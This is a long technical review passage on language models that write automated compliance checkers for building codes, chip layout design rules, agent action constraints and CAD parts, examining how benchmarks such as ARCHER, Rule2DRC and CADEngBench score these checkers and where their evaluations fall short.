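ARCHER uses language models to write the checking program, which then runs without them. For each rule, experts supply a flow chart and two building models in which they have labelled every relevant element with the correct verdict. ARCHER uses one building model for training and the other for the final test.

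A *planner* agent writes a coding plan, and a *generator* agent writes a Python program from it. An *evaluator* agent runs the program on the training building, compares the resulting verdicts with the experts' labels and sends the generator feedback on what to fix. The cycle repeats up to 30 times and stops early if every verdict matches. If the evaluator traces a failure to the plan, it can return the plan to the planner for revision, at most twice.

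The study covers ten requirements based on real codes of practice, ranging from the parking bay rule to the spacing of sewer manholes and the route from a room to an escape stair. The training buildings have 245 labelled elements and the test buildings have 270. For nine of the ten requirements, the test building includes a situation that the training building lacks. In the parking test, one bay lies on a floor that slopes at 25 degrees. The bay is 5.05 m long but measures only about 4.6 m on the floor plan, so a program that takes the length from the plan rejects it by mistake.

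To score a program, Anand and colleagues use *union accuracy*. If y is the program's set of verdicts and y* the experts',

A(y, y*) = (elements to which both give the same verdict) / (elements to which either gives a verdict)

An example with four parking bays illustrates union accuracy. Experts pass bays 1 and 2 and fail bays 3 and 4. A column intrudes on bay 4, so the program cannot measure the bay and silently skips it. The program's other three verdicts are correct. It would score 3/3 if skipped bays were excluded, but its union accuracy is 3/4 because the denominator includes bay 4.

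This penalty is useful because a skipped bay looks the same as an approved one to anyone reading a list of violations. But the measure treats all mistakes alike. The program would also score 3/4 if it returned PASS for bay 4, which is a false pass, or MANUAL_CHECK, which would have a person inspect the bay and probably find the column.

### What ARCHER achieved

Anand and colleagues compared six set-ups, each with four language models.

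| Set-up | What the language model works with |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rule only |
| 1 | The rule and the training building, on which it can run its program |
| 2 | The same, plus its score against the experts' labels |
| 3 | The same as set-up 2, plus an explicit planning step |
| 4 | Planner, generator and evaluator agents, called in whatever order another language model chooses |
| 5 (ARCHER) | Planner, generator and evaluator agents in a fixed loop |

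Mean union accuracy over the four models rose from 0.468 with the rule only to 0.850 with ARCHER. ARCHER was the best set-up for every model, but the models differed widely:

| Model with ARCHER | Where it runs | Union accuracy | Mean cost per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Outside provider | 0.976 | $4.59 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Outside provider | 0.913 | $4.00 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | Can run in an organisation's own cloud | 0.954 | $1.20 |
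| GPT-OSS-120B, compressed | One machine on the premises | 0.556 | $0.56 |

When a single agent also saw its score against the labels, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 0.663 to 0.573 and GPT-OSS's fell from 0.475 to 0.172. Anand and colleagues think weaker models can't turn detailed scores into targeted corrections unless the work is split between agents.

The rules also differed in difficulty. Accuracy across all models and set-ups averaged 0.80 for the parking-bay rule, which requires measuring one element, and 0.49 for the sewer rule, which requires the program to work out from touching pipes which manholes are connected. The most expensive rule, on the clear width of staircases, cost $24.35 with GPT-5.5, more than half of that model's total for all ten rules.

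The test is small enough that one element can noticeably change a score. Judging by the scores for each rule, GPT-5.5's programs agreed with the experts on 267 of the 270 elements and gave one verdict on an element that the experts had not labelled. The door-height rule has only seven test elements, so one wrong door accounts for 1.4 of the 2.4 percentage points by which GPT-5.5 missed a perfect score. Each combination of model and set-up appears to have been run only once, so how much the scores vary between runs is unknown.

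### Which version of the program gets the score

ARCHER can write 30 or more versions of the program for each rule. The score depends on which version is counted, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The results section refers to the "best-scoring checkpoint" (saved version) without defining "best". A formula selects the version that agrees most with the experts on the test building. The pseudocode instead returns the last version written and does not use the test building in the loop.

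The scores are fair if the pseudocode describes what happened, or if "best" means best on the training building, but they are too high if Anand and colleagues chose versions by their test scores. Suppose each version of the door-height program has an 80% chance of judging each door correctly, independently of other doors and versions. Versions would then score 80% on average, and only 21% would get all seven doors right. But among ten versions, there is about a 90% chance that at least one would be perfect, and its score would be the one published. Successive versions of a real program resemble each other, so the true effect would be smaller.

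Using expert labels to pick the best version would also favour ARCHER over the simpler set-ups, which probably write fewer versions and so have fewer chances of a lucky one. This advantage seems unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. Still, a city could not pick a version this way, because it has no expert labels for a building it has not yet reviewed. The score of 0.976 is therefore best read as an upper estimate until someone reports the score of the version a city would have received.

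The paper also reports a figure of 0.992 for using the cheapest of the most accurate models for each rule. Choosing those models requires knowing the test results, which Anand and colleagues acknowledge by calling the method an "oracle".

The paper lists several other limits. The costs exclude the time experts spend writing the flow charts and labelling the buildings, which may well cost more than a few dollars per rule. ARCHER also treats each rule in isolation, so it cannot represent cases where one clause relaxes a limit for buildings that satisfy another, or where two clauses contradict each other. When a program falls short of a perfect score, it can be hard to tell whether the flow chart, the labels or the code is at fault.

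### Checkers that compile but judge wrongly

Alnuzha and Bloch (2026) give the language model much less help in *Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs for Adaptive Design Review*. They built an add-in for Revit, a widely used program for modeling buildings. A designer types a rule in plain English, and Gemini 3 Pro looks for a matching rule in a library. If there is none, it writes a new checker. If the code does not compile, the add-in sends the error messages back to the model, for up to three attempts. The designer reviews the results and decides whether to save the checker for later projects.

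The library worked well: the model picked the right stored rule for all 30 requests. For new rules, the outcome depended on the kind of rule, with five attempts at each:

| New rule | Correct checkers |
|---|---|
| Ratio of a beam's span to its depth | 5 of 5 |
| Minimum door width | 5 of 5 |
| Bathroom doors open outwards | 3 of 5 |
| Bathroom doors do not hit furniture or fixtures | 1 of 5 |

Only one of the six failures was a program that would not compile. The other five ran normally but returned wrong verdicts, which no compiler can detect. Alnuzha and Bloch therefore rely on the designer's review to catch such errors. If the designer misses one, the saved checker will repeat it on every later project.

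Even the score of three out of five for outward-opening doors is weak evidence. Every bathroom door in the test building opened outwards, so a program that passes everything would have given the same result as a correct checker. Alnuzha and Bloch later ran the saved checkers on a different building, and the results matched a manual check. They also recommend putting deliberate violations into a test model to see whether the checker finds them, which would have made the first test much more informative.

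Fuchs and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich set a harder task. The language model GLM-4.7 had to write checkers that work on buildings it had never seen, whose models came from other sources and followed other conventions. They used 16 rules from classes 1 to 3 and 12 building models, with four each for training, validation, and the final test. They took the correct answers from Solibri's commercial model checker. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the checker reports. It ranges from 0 for a checker that finds no real violations to 1 for a perfect one.

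| Rule class | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (stored value) | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 2 (derived value or relationship) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 3 (additional geometry) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| All | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The class 1 rules did worse than class 2 on the test buildings, although they should have been the easiest. A program can easily read a stored value only if it knows where to find it. The slab-thickness checker was perfect in training but scored zero in the test, where a file stored the thickness under the German word "Dicke". Elsewhere, one property gave a riser height of 55 cm, which is too high for a step, while another gave 18 cm. These are ordinary causes of failure, but the class 1 result rests on only eight violations in the test buildings, so the exact figure means little.

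In class 2, the checker for rooms with too few doors found only 4 of 25 violations, because it relied on recorded room-to-door links that were often incomplete or missing. Class 3 checkers frequently replaced precise shapes with rough boxes. The exception was the checker for wheelchair turning circles, which made no errors on the test buildings, although they contained only two violations. Fitting a circle into a room's outline requires no assumptions about how the architect organised the file. The consistency of the data across files seems to predict a checker's success at least as well as the class of the rule does.

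The procedure could also accept a checker that didn't work. The checker for two doors in series, which need 1,220 mm between them, found none of the eight violations in the training buildings. The validation buildings had no violations of that rule, so the checker scored a perfect 1.00 there by reporting none, and the system saved it without another attempt. It then missed both violations in the test.

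The 0.40 here and ARCHER's 0.976 are not directly comparable, partly because union accuracy gives credit for every compliant element that the program passes. If 3 doors out of 100 are too narrow and a checker passes them all, its union accuracy is 0.97 and its F1 score is 0. ARCHER also had a stronger model, an expert's flow chart for each rule, and test buildings from the same team as the training buildings. Fuchs and colleagues gave their model each rule's text and parameters, but some of Solibri's rules contain sub-rules that the text does not mention. The Munich test is closer to daily conditions in a city that receives models from hundreds of architects. Results like ARCHER's may be possible if the city first enforces strict modelling standards. Newer language models would probably write better geometry code, but they would still have to work with files that have missing data.

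### Knowing the intent and reading the code

Anand and colleagues describe a split between "authority over intent" and "authority over implementation". The official who knows what a parking rule is for usually can't read the program that applies it, and the programmer doesn't know which interpretation the official would accept. The e-PlanCheck team had the same problem when developers worked from other people's interview notes. Having a language model write the program instead of a programmer doesn't bring the two kinds of knowledge together.

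The paper prints one of ARCHER's programs in full, nearly 400 lines of Python for a rule that motorcycle bays at a certain address must be at least 1.2 m by 2.5 m. Three details show how much a reader can miss:

- The program compares the building's address with "123 smith road" and returns NA unless the match is exact, apart from capitals and spacing. If the architect enters "123 Smith Rd", or adds a second line with the city, every motorcycle bay in the building is exempt.
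- It allows a tolerance of 5 mm, so a bay 1.196 m wide passes.
- It measures the bay on the floor plan. A bay 2.6 m long on a 25-degree slope measures 2.36 m and fails, the same mistake that the parking test was designed to catch.

An official would spot the trouble with the address if someone described it in words, but the flow chart would probably only have a box for whether the address is correct. A programmer would see the exact comparison but might not suspect that architects write addresses in different ways. The 5 mm tolerance may be sensible, but someone with authority over the rule should have approved it.

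One remedy is a notation that both people can read. Solihin and Eastman proposed *conceptual graphs*, diagrams with boxes for building elements, ovals for the relations between them and diamonds for calculations. The graphs break a rule into small parts and show which data each part needs. ARCHER's flow charts serve a similar purpose but omit details such as how to measure a bay, and the four methods differed on those details.

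Experts may also disagree. A study by the industry group Fiatech, cited by Solihin and Eastman, found that officers interpret the same rule differently depending on their experience and where they work. If a single expert writes the flow chart and labels both buildings, the program will learn that person's interpretation and score well when tested against it. Having a second official independently label some of the same elements would reveal disputed cases before they are written into code.

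Labelled examples are probably the most practical way for officials who don't know Python to help test the checks, because they can still judge whether a particular parking bay complies. The examples help only if they include awkward cases. An undersized motorcycle bay at "123 Smith Road, Singapore", labelled FAIL, would have exposed the address problem in one run.

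## Choosing a checker and testing it

The design rule check, used by chip designers, is one of the most mature checkers in engineering. The foundry, the factory that will make the chip, sets the rules and publishes them as text for engineers and as a script for the checking program. The program measures every shape in the layout and lists each violation with its position. The designer fixes each violation or asks for a waiver, a recorded decision to accept it.

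A script for an advanced chip can contain millions of checks and take hours or days to run, according to Ferguson in *Design rule checking in today's integrated circuit design environment*, a blog post from the software vendor Siemens EDA. Designers can run a subset in minutes while they are still drawing and leave the full script for sign-off, where they use software that the foundry has certified.

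Flexcompute's *Design Rule Check*, a vendor's tutorial, shows a small run on an optical transceiver chip. The program took six seconds and reported 149 violations, all on the second metal layer. Wires were too narrow in 96 places, and the spacing was too small in 53. After the designer widened the wires to 10 micrometres, a second run found no violations.

### One spacing rule on two rectangles

The foundry SkyWater has made its rules public. In SkyWater PDK's *Periphery Rules* (a PDK is the design kit that a foundry gives its customers), rule m1.2 requires at least 0.140 µm between pieces of metal on the first metal layer. In KLayout, a free program for viewing and checking layouts, the rule takes one line:

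`metal1.space(0.14).output("m1.2", "metal1 spacing")`

Suppose rectangle A extends from (0, 0) to (1.000, 0.200), in micrometres, and rectangle B has the same size with its lower left corner at (1.139, 0). A's right edge is at x = 1.000 and B's left edge is at x = 1.139, so the gap is 0.139 µm, one nanometre less than the rule requires. KLayout's *Design Rule Checks (DRC) Basics* explains that the program returns an *edge pair*, the two stretches of edge that are too close, and files it under the name of the rule, so the designer can see which rule the layout broke and where.

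The distance between two rectangles in any position is √(dx² + dy²), where dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical gaps between them. A gap is zero if the rectangles overlap in that direction.

| B's lower left corner | dx | dy | Distance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.139, 0) | 0.139 | 0 | 0.139 | Violation |
| (1.140, 0) | 0.140 | 0 | 0.140 | Pass |
| (1.100, 0.300) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.141 | Pass |
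| (1.000, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |

The third verdict depends on how the program measures. A program that compared each gap separately with the limit would measure 0.100 µm twice and reject the layout. The wording of m1.2, "Spacing of metal1 to metal1", fits both methods. Debian's *drcSimpleTests_91.drc*, a test file from KLayout's source code, runs the same 600-nanometre spacing check under a series of such measurement settings.

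In the last row, A and B touch. KLayout joins touching shapes by default, so it treats them as one piece of metal with no gap to measure. If A and B were supposed to carry different signals, the layout contains a short circuit that the spacing rule doesn't flag.

### Comparing the layout with the circuit

A second program, the *layout-versus-schematic* comparison (LVS), catches the short circuit. It works out from the shapes which components the layout contains and how they connect, then compares this list, called a netlist, with the netlist of the circuit the engineers designed. An LVS script for SkyWater's process, hosted by FOSS EDA Tools, takes the layout and the reference netlist as inputs and saves the netlist it extracts. Because A and B touch, the extracted netlist has one wire where the reference has two, so the comparison fails.

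The two checks catch different faults. When B is 0.139 µm away, LVS passes because every connection is correct, but the foundry may not be able to keep the wires apart.

A layout that passes both checks can still be useless. If an engineer put an AND gate in the schematic where the product needs an OR gate, a faithful layout will satisfy the foundry's rules and match the schematic. Finding that mistake requires testing what the circuit does. LVS is also less informative when one AI system produces both the schematic and the layout, because a misunderstanding in the schematic carries over into the layout and the two still match.

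### Testing the checker itself

Many faults in a checking script do not stop it from running. In KLayout, `width(3.0)` requires a width of 3 µm, but `width(3)` requires three *database units*, which are usually nanometres. SkyWater's rule for one protective layer sets a minimum width of 3.000 µm. If a programmer left out the ".0", the script would accept shapes a thousandth of that width.

Default settings can also hide violations. According to KLayout's *DRC Runsets*, the program doesn't by default measure through a shape that lies in between, which usually makes sense. But if one layer is part of another, the overlapping shapes can block the measurement between the layers, so the script misses a real violation.

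Someone writing a checking script may have to choose between two functions that each give wrong results in some cases. On KLayout's forum, a user named Laurent described one function that raised a false alarm when checking a 1.0 µm spacing rule. The obvious replacement removed the false alarm but missed a real error in a notch, a narrow gap between two parts of the same shape.

To find such faults, a tester runs the script on layouts whose correct verdicts are already known. The most useful layouts pass or fail by the smallest possible margin. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Rule2DRC*, test a minimum separation of 5.0 µm with three layouts:

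- At 4.999 µm the script should report a violation. A script with an unapproved tolerance, like the 5 mm in ARCHER's program for motorcycle bays, would not.
- At 5.000 µm it should report nothing. A script that requires *more than* 5 µm would raise a false alarm.
- At 5.001 µm it should also report nothing. If it wrongly rejects 5.000 but accepts 5.001, the comparison is probably at fault. If it rejects both, the limit is probably too high.

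The tests also include layouts in which shapes partly overlap, lie one inside the other, or don't overlap at all. A script that looks only for crossing edges would miss a forbidden shape that lies entirely inside another.

Each set needs both passing and failing layouts. Fuchs and colleagues' door checker scored a perfect 1.00 on buildings with no violations, so that score doesn't show whether it can detect one. The method also works outside chip design. For example, a tester could make a door one millimetre too narrow, or schedule the removal of props an hour before the concrete is strong enough.

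### Why similar code is a poor test

Some earlier studies scored a generated script by how closely its text resembled a correct one. But programmers can write the same rule in very different ways. Kim, Byun and colleagues give the example of a rule that keeps two kinds of region 0.550 µm apart. One script measures the distance, and another enlarges one region by 0.550 µm and checks whether it touches the other. The researchers count both scripts as correct, but a text comparison would penalise the second. A text comparison would also barely penalise a misplaced decimal point, even though that error ruins the script.

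I would add that even the two "equivalent" scripts can disagree.

Enlarging a rectangle usually leaves its corners square. If a neighbour lies diagonally, 0.5 µm away both horizontally and vertically, the enlarged rectangle overlaps it and the second script reports a violation. The first script passes the same layout because the straight-line distance is 0.71 µm. Only running both scripts on a diagonal layout would reveal the difference.

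### Rule2DRC: language models as authors of checking scripts

Rule2DRC is a benchmark of 1,000 rules with 13,921 test layouts. A language model gets a rule in English and KLayout's documentation, and has to write the script. The rules come from three sources:

- 310 come from SkyWater's published rules, after the team removed ambiguous ones.
- 490 are invented rules that combine several layers and operations, as rules for advanced chips do.
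- 200 are invented rules that use rare commands.

The SkyWater rules took two months of manual work. GPT-5.2 drafted the invented ones, which people then reviewed and corrected over another month.

A script solves a task only if it agrees with the reference script on every test layout for that rule, an average of about 14 layouts. Agreement depends on whether the script reports a violation in a layout, not on where it reports one. A script that marks the wrong pair of wires in a faulty layout therefore gets full credit, although it would send a designer to the wrong place.

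Kim, Byun and colleagues also tested ways to choose the best of several scripts. Their own method, SplitTester, works as follows:

1. The language model writes up to 20 scripts for a rule.
2. It creates eight test layouts and predicts the correct verdict for each.
3. SplitTester runs every script on every layout and groups the scripts that gave identical verdicts.
4. It picks a large group that agrees well with the predictions and asks the model for a new layout on which scripts in that group would disagree. It repeats this up to eight times, but stops early if a new layout fails to split the group.
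5. The model compares the three best scripts on the layouts where they disagree, and picks one.

The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest of the three models tested, with 20 scripts to choose from. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Method | Correct | Does not run | Runs but gives a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One script, no selection | 32.5% | 48.5% | 19.0% |
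| Model picks without running the scripts | 37.6% | 47.5% | 14.9% |
| Eight generated tests | 59.4% | 4.2% | 36.4% |
| SplitTester | 63.8% | 4.1% | 32.1% |

SplitTester nearly doubled the share of correct scripts, mostly by avoiding scripts that crash. Among scripts that ran, 63% were correct without selection and 67% with SplitTester. The share of rules with a script that runs but is wrong somewhere rose from 19% to 32%. The team will find these errors harder to notice than crashes, because a wrong verdict looks like any other. Many of the faulty scripts are nearly right, however. The mean F1 score with SplitTester was 85.6 out of 100, even with crashes counted as zero.

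In 28% of the tasks, none of the 20 scripts was correct, so no selection method could have helped. Difficulty also varied widely. With a single script, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B solved 39.2% of the SkyWater rules but only 5.0% of the rules with several constraints. All three models are fairly small open models, and leading models would probably do better.

The models often predicted the wrong verdict for their own test layouts. The error rate was 15.7% for GPT-OSS-120B and 37.6% for the weakest model, Qwen3-30B. Such predictions can help to rank scripts, but a team needs correct answers from another source to find out whether a checker works.

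### DRC-Coder and the rule nobody wrote down

An earlier system, *DRC-Coder* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025), took its correct answers from a commercial checker. The researchers wanted a fast approximate checker to use inside a layout tool, because the commercial program is too slow to run after every change. For a cell with 22 devices, the commercial program takes 215 seconds and a checker of this kind takes 0.05 seconds.

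In DRC-Coder, one GPT-4o agent interprets each rule from its text and diagrams, and another writes the code to check it. The system runs the code on 207 layouts, compares the results with the commercial program's reports, and tells the agents which violations the code missed or reported wrongly. After an average of 2.3 rounds and 210 seconds per rule, the code matched the commercial program on all seven rules, for an F1 score of 1.000. GPT-4o scored 0.631 when it wrote the code from a single prompt.

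However, the agents were scored on the same 207 layouts that were used to give them feedback. They could reproduce answers they had access to, but this is weaker evidence of how they would perform on new layouts. Kim, Byun and colleagues raise this objection, and add that a team writing rules for a new process often has no labelled layouts.

The commercial reports also revealed a condition missing from the foundry's description of one spacing rule. The description covers only the distance between pieces of metal, but the commercial program also required a minimum distance between the metal and the edge of the cell. A tester who built layouts from the written rule would have had no reason to include this case, so a checker without the edge condition would have passed every test.

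### Fixed programs and language models as checkers

In these systems, a language model writes a fixed program that checks the plans. A language model can also read each plan and decide whether to accept it. A fixed program gives the same verdict every time and does arithmetic reliably, so a tester can find a fault and a programmer can correct it permanently. But it can apply only the rules written into it.

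*VerAct*, by Nguyen, addresses agents that exceed medication limits, break financial thresholds or skip required steps. A language model proposes each action, and a symbolic checker, which applies explicit rules, decides whether to allow it. Nguyen compared this method with having language models verify their own actions, over 28,080 episodes with four language models. VerAct reached 80.1% success with no constraint violations. Performance fell by 41% when the models verified their own actions, which Nguyen attributes to confusion about time (62.9%) and errors in arithmetic (33.5%).

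These figures are hard to interpret exactly because the abstract doesn't define success, and the 41% could be a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. The two percentages for causes are presumably shares of the errors. Zero violations is less impressive if the experiment counted violations with the same rules the checker enforced, because any working checker would then produce zero. A checker that blocked everything would also produce zero violations, so the 80.1% is more informative.

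Nguyen also tested guardrails that rely on generated code, and these reached only 15.4%. These guardrails are also programs, so using a program can't by itself explain VerAct's success. The quality of the program's rules probably matters more.

A model could get the timing wrong. Suppose a label allows four doses in any 24 hours, and someone took doses at 21:00 on Monday and at 08:00, 13:00 and 18:00 on Tuesday. A fifth dose at 20:30 on Tuesday would break the limit, but a model that counts only Tuesday's three doses would allow it. A program that subtracts the times would count all four. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested four language models on such questions and found that they often gave answers that looked confident but lacked medical support, and that timing was among the causes.

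Still, language models sometimes work as checkers. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of a set of block-stacking puzzles at first and 89.3% after criticising its own plans, with no outside checker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 68% to 89.5%, but the smaller Gemma-2 27B did not improve on these puzzles. On PlanBench, GPT-5's direct verdicts were 99.6% accurate. Nguyen's conclusion that self-checking fails is therefore too broad, at least for short puzzles and capable models.

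A checker with high average accuracy can still misjudge a particular plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a model that generates an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to criticise it. If a rule involves only dates, quantities or a required order, a fixed program seems the better choice even if a model would usually get it right, because the program takes little compute and people can test it on cases at the rule's limit.

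### Judging plans without a formal rule

Some faults are hard to express as rules. A robot that picks up a remote control while making a sandwich has broken no physical law, and a programmer could hardly list every object that is irrelevant to every task. Language models have an advantage in catching faults of this kind.

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested this on 100 recordings of people directing a simulated robot through household tasks. One language model, the judge, marks steps as unnecessary or missing and gives a reason. Another, the planner, revises the sequence. The two repeat this until the judge has no more objections, for up to five rounds. Hariharan and colleagues labelled 1,408 actions by hand for comparison. On a single pass, the judges did much better than a rule-based program:

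| Judge | Share of faulty steps it found | Share of its objections that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 85% |
| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% |

With repeated rounds, the first figure reached 84 to 89% for Gemini 2.5, but DeepSeek-R1 did not improve. The paper's headline result of "up to 90% recall and 100% precision" combines the best figures from two judges. One found 90% of the faults, but only 80% of its objections were correct. The other's objections were all correct, but it found at most 68% of the faults.

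Within three rounds, 96.5% of the sequences had settled, meaning that the judge flagged no more faults. Settled sequences could still have faults, because the judges made consistent errors. They missed cases where the robot picked up an object long before using it, and they sometimes flagged necessary preparation as a fault. Most of the faults were wasteful rather than dangerous, so the experiment is better evidence that models can make a plan more efficient than that they can assess whether it is safe.

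The two kinds of checker can work together. *VReAct* (2026) describes an agent whose output first goes through *gates*, which are fixed checks, and then to a model judge, which assesses only what the gates cannot. This division makes sense because a fixed check can detect a missing field without the cost of running a model.

Some rules are vague only because nobody has made them precise. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents and found that 85% lacked concrete policies. Before an organisation gives a model judge a rule such as "avoid unreasonable refunds", it could ask its staff whether they have a limit in mind. If they have one, such as $200, a program can enforce that limit.

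### How many approved plans are infeasible

How far to trust an approval depends on more than the checker's error rate. In an invented example, an AI system produces 1,000 plans, 300 of them infeasible. The checker catches 95% of the plans that break one of its rules and wrongly rejects 5% of the others.

If the rules are complete, the checker approves 15 of the 300 infeasible plans and 665 of the 700 feasible ones. Of the 680 plans it approves, 15 (2.2%) are infeasible.

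Now suppose that a fifth of the infeasible plans (60) break no written rule. The checker can't distinguish them from feasible plans, so it rejects only 5% of them, the rate at which it wrongly rejects feasible plans.

| | Approved with complete rules | Approved with missing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible plans that break a written rule | 15 of 300 | 12 of 240 |
| Infeasible plans that break no written rule | none exist | 57 of 60 |
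| Feasible plans | 665 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| All approved plans | 680 | 734 |
| Share of approved plans that are infeasible | 2.2% | 9.4% |

In general, let q be the share of plans that are infeasible, u the share of those that break no written rule, c the share of covered breaches that the checker catches, and a the share of other plans that it wrongly rejects. The share of all plans that are false passes is

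F = q · [(1 − u)(1 − c) + u(1 − a)]

and the share of approved plans that are infeasible is F / [F + (1 − q)(1 − a)].

If the written rules don't cover a fifth of the faults, improving the program helps little. Even if it caught every breach of a written rule, 57 of 722 approved plans, or 7.9%, would be infeasible. A checker with complete rules would do equally well if it caught only 81% of breaches. If the team instead left the program unchanged and wrote rules for half of the uncovered faults, the infeasible share of approved plans would fall to 5.9%.

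The share of rejections that are false alarms also depends on how many plans are infeasible. If the AI system improved until only 30 of the 1,000 plans were infeasible, a checker with complete rules would reject about 77, and roughly 49 of those would be false alarms. Staff who find that most rejections are mistaken may start to ignore them.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) recommends reporting two numbers for checks on an agent's actions. *Applicability* is the share of actions that the checker admits and that turn out correct, and *safety* is the share of admitted actions that don't go wrong unnoticed. In the example, applicability is 66.5% with or without the missing rules, but safety falls from 97.8% to 90.6% when the rules are missing. A checker can also hold back plans when its confidence is low, which can raise safety but lower applicability. This works only if the checker can detect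 signs of a problem, and a plan that breaks no written rule may show none.

Tests based on the written rules would give the same 95% in both columns of the table. To estimate u, a team needs infeasible plans from a source other than its own rules, such as past projects that failed or plans that an experienced builder rejected. It can then count how many break a written rule. Rules may be missing from a checker for mundane reasons. In a checking script for SkyWater's process on FOSS EDA Tools, someone disabled the line for rule nwell.4, so the script never tests that rule. A script could also include the ordinary 0.140 µm spacing rule but omit rule m1.3b, which requires 0.280 µm beside very large pieces of metal. It would then correctly measure a 0.200 µm gap beside such a piece but approve it.

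## Testing whether a designed part is valid, makeable and strong enough

A foundry publishes most of the limits that a chip layout must meet, but machine parts seldom come with such a list. Their limits depend on how a workshop will make the part, what the part attaches to and what loads it carries, so engineers use several checks and start with those that take the least effort.

Suppose a language model writes a CAD program for an aluminium bracket. The bracket is a flat bar, 20 mm wide and 5 mm thick, that sticks out 100 mm from a wall and carries 200 newtons (the weight of about 20 kg) at its tip.

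| Check | Question for the bracket | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Does the script finish and write a file? | A file with a broken or empty shape |
| The solid is valid | Is the surface closed, with no faces crossing? | A valid solid of the wrong size or shape |
| Dimensions and manufacturing limits | Is the bar 20 mm wide, and can someone drill its screw holes? | Requirements that nobody listed |
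| Parameter changes | If the bar becomes longer, do the screw holes stay in place? | Changes to several dimensions at once |
| Fit | Do the holes line up with those in the wall plate? | Variation between manufactured parts |
| Strength | Does the bar carry 200 N with enough margin? | Loads that nobody specified |

The later checks take more work because someone has to describe the neighbouring parts and the loads. Computer time has little to do with the order of the checks. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that sets up and runs structural analyses, and the agent took under eight seconds for a typical strength calculation. The paper notes that engineers still take hours to days to analyse a real object.

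### Running the program and checking the solid

*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tests whether eight language models can write a program to build each of 300 parts from written briefs and pictures. To pass the first stage, a program has to run, create at least one valid solid and export it to STEP, the usual format for exchanging CAD models. The evaluator then reads the file back in, because some shapes exist in memory but don't survive the export.

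Dong, Li and Wu (2026), in *MUSE*, a benchmark of 106 objects such as chairs and card holders, split validity into four tests:

- The surface has no openings.
- The faces join in a way that separates inside from outside. An edge shared by three faces, for example, would fail.
- No solid's surface passes through itself.
- Separate parts don't occupy the same space.

Invalid geometry can be very hard to spot. In *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra design a six-legged robot chassis. The design met all twelve listed requirements, and 904 of its 907 solids were valid. The other three were motor supports in which a hole just touched the outer face along a line, so the wall there had no thickness.

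A model made entirely of valid solids can still be useless. In another test, GPT-6 Astra rebuilt a wheeled chassis from pictures that gave no dimensions. In one version, all 45 solids were valid, but the chassis was 202 mm long instead of the original's 429 mm.

### Dimensions and manufacturing limits

The next stage of CADEngBench compares the solid with the brief, including its overall size and the number, diameter and position of its holes. It also applies three manufacturing limits where they are relevant:

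- Walls are at least 1.0 mm thick.
- Holes are at least 2.0 mm in diameter.
- A hole's depth is at most eight times its diameter, because long thin drills bend and break.

Of the 2,400 generated programs, 1,030 (43%) produced a valid solid, but only 432 of those met the requirements and manufacturing limits. A team that checked only for a valid solid would have accepted 598 faulty parts, more than half of the parts it approved.

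These rates probably understate what a current system can do. Each model gave one response per part and could not run its program, read the error message and try again. The eight models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are well behind the best available now, and Singh and colleagues ran them with little or no reasoning. The paper's sample briefs also call for attention to minimum wall thickness and hole geometry without giving the numbers, so a model may have broken limits it was never given. The gap between the rates of valid and correct solids is more likely to persist than the exact percentages.

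The three limits are also a crude test of whether the part can be made. They don't cover whether a cutting tool can reach a surface, whether a moulded part will come out of its mould, or how accurate the dimensions must be. Singh and colleagues describe them as screens, not manufacturing certification.

Many manufacturing limits depend on the process. Dong and colleagues list some typical ones:

| Process | Limits on the part | Usual accuracy |
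|---|---|---|
| Milling | No edge of 2,000 mm or more; the cutter's radius limits inside corners | ±0.05 to 0.10 mm |
| Laser cutting | Flat shapes only, less than 5 mm thick | ±0.05 to 0.20 mm |
| 3D printing | Fits within 300 × 300 × 300 mm | ±0.10 to 0.50 mm |

According to this table, a workshop could mill the 5 mm bracket but not laser-cut it from 5 mm sheet, so a checker needs to know the intended process to judge whether the part can be made.

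### Manufacturability judged by rubric

A program can apply the size limits in the table, but it is harder to write a rule for whether a chair's joints suit the chosen material. MUSE uses a language model as the judge for such questions. For each object, another model writes a rubric from the design specification, the reference drawings and the tables of materials and processes. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then looks at four drawn views of the generated object and answers six yes-or-no questions:

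1. Does it perform its function?
2. Will it stand up to use?
3. Are the gaps and clearances right for the process?
4. Can the chosen process make it from the chosen material?
5. Are all the parts present and connected to the right neighbours?
6. Will the joints go together?

Only designs that have passed the four validity tests reach the judge. GPT-5.5 did best. Of its 106 designs, 77% came from programs that ran, 69% were also valid, and the judge rated 48% manufacturable. The judge therefore rejected about three in ten of the valid designs.

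To test the judge, Dong and colleagues asked four people to answer the same questions about outputs for 20 of the objects. The judge's answers correlated with theirs at 0.71 for single questions and 0.84 for a design's average score. The judge is therefore better at ranking designs than at answering individual questions about a design, which are the answers a manufacturer needs.

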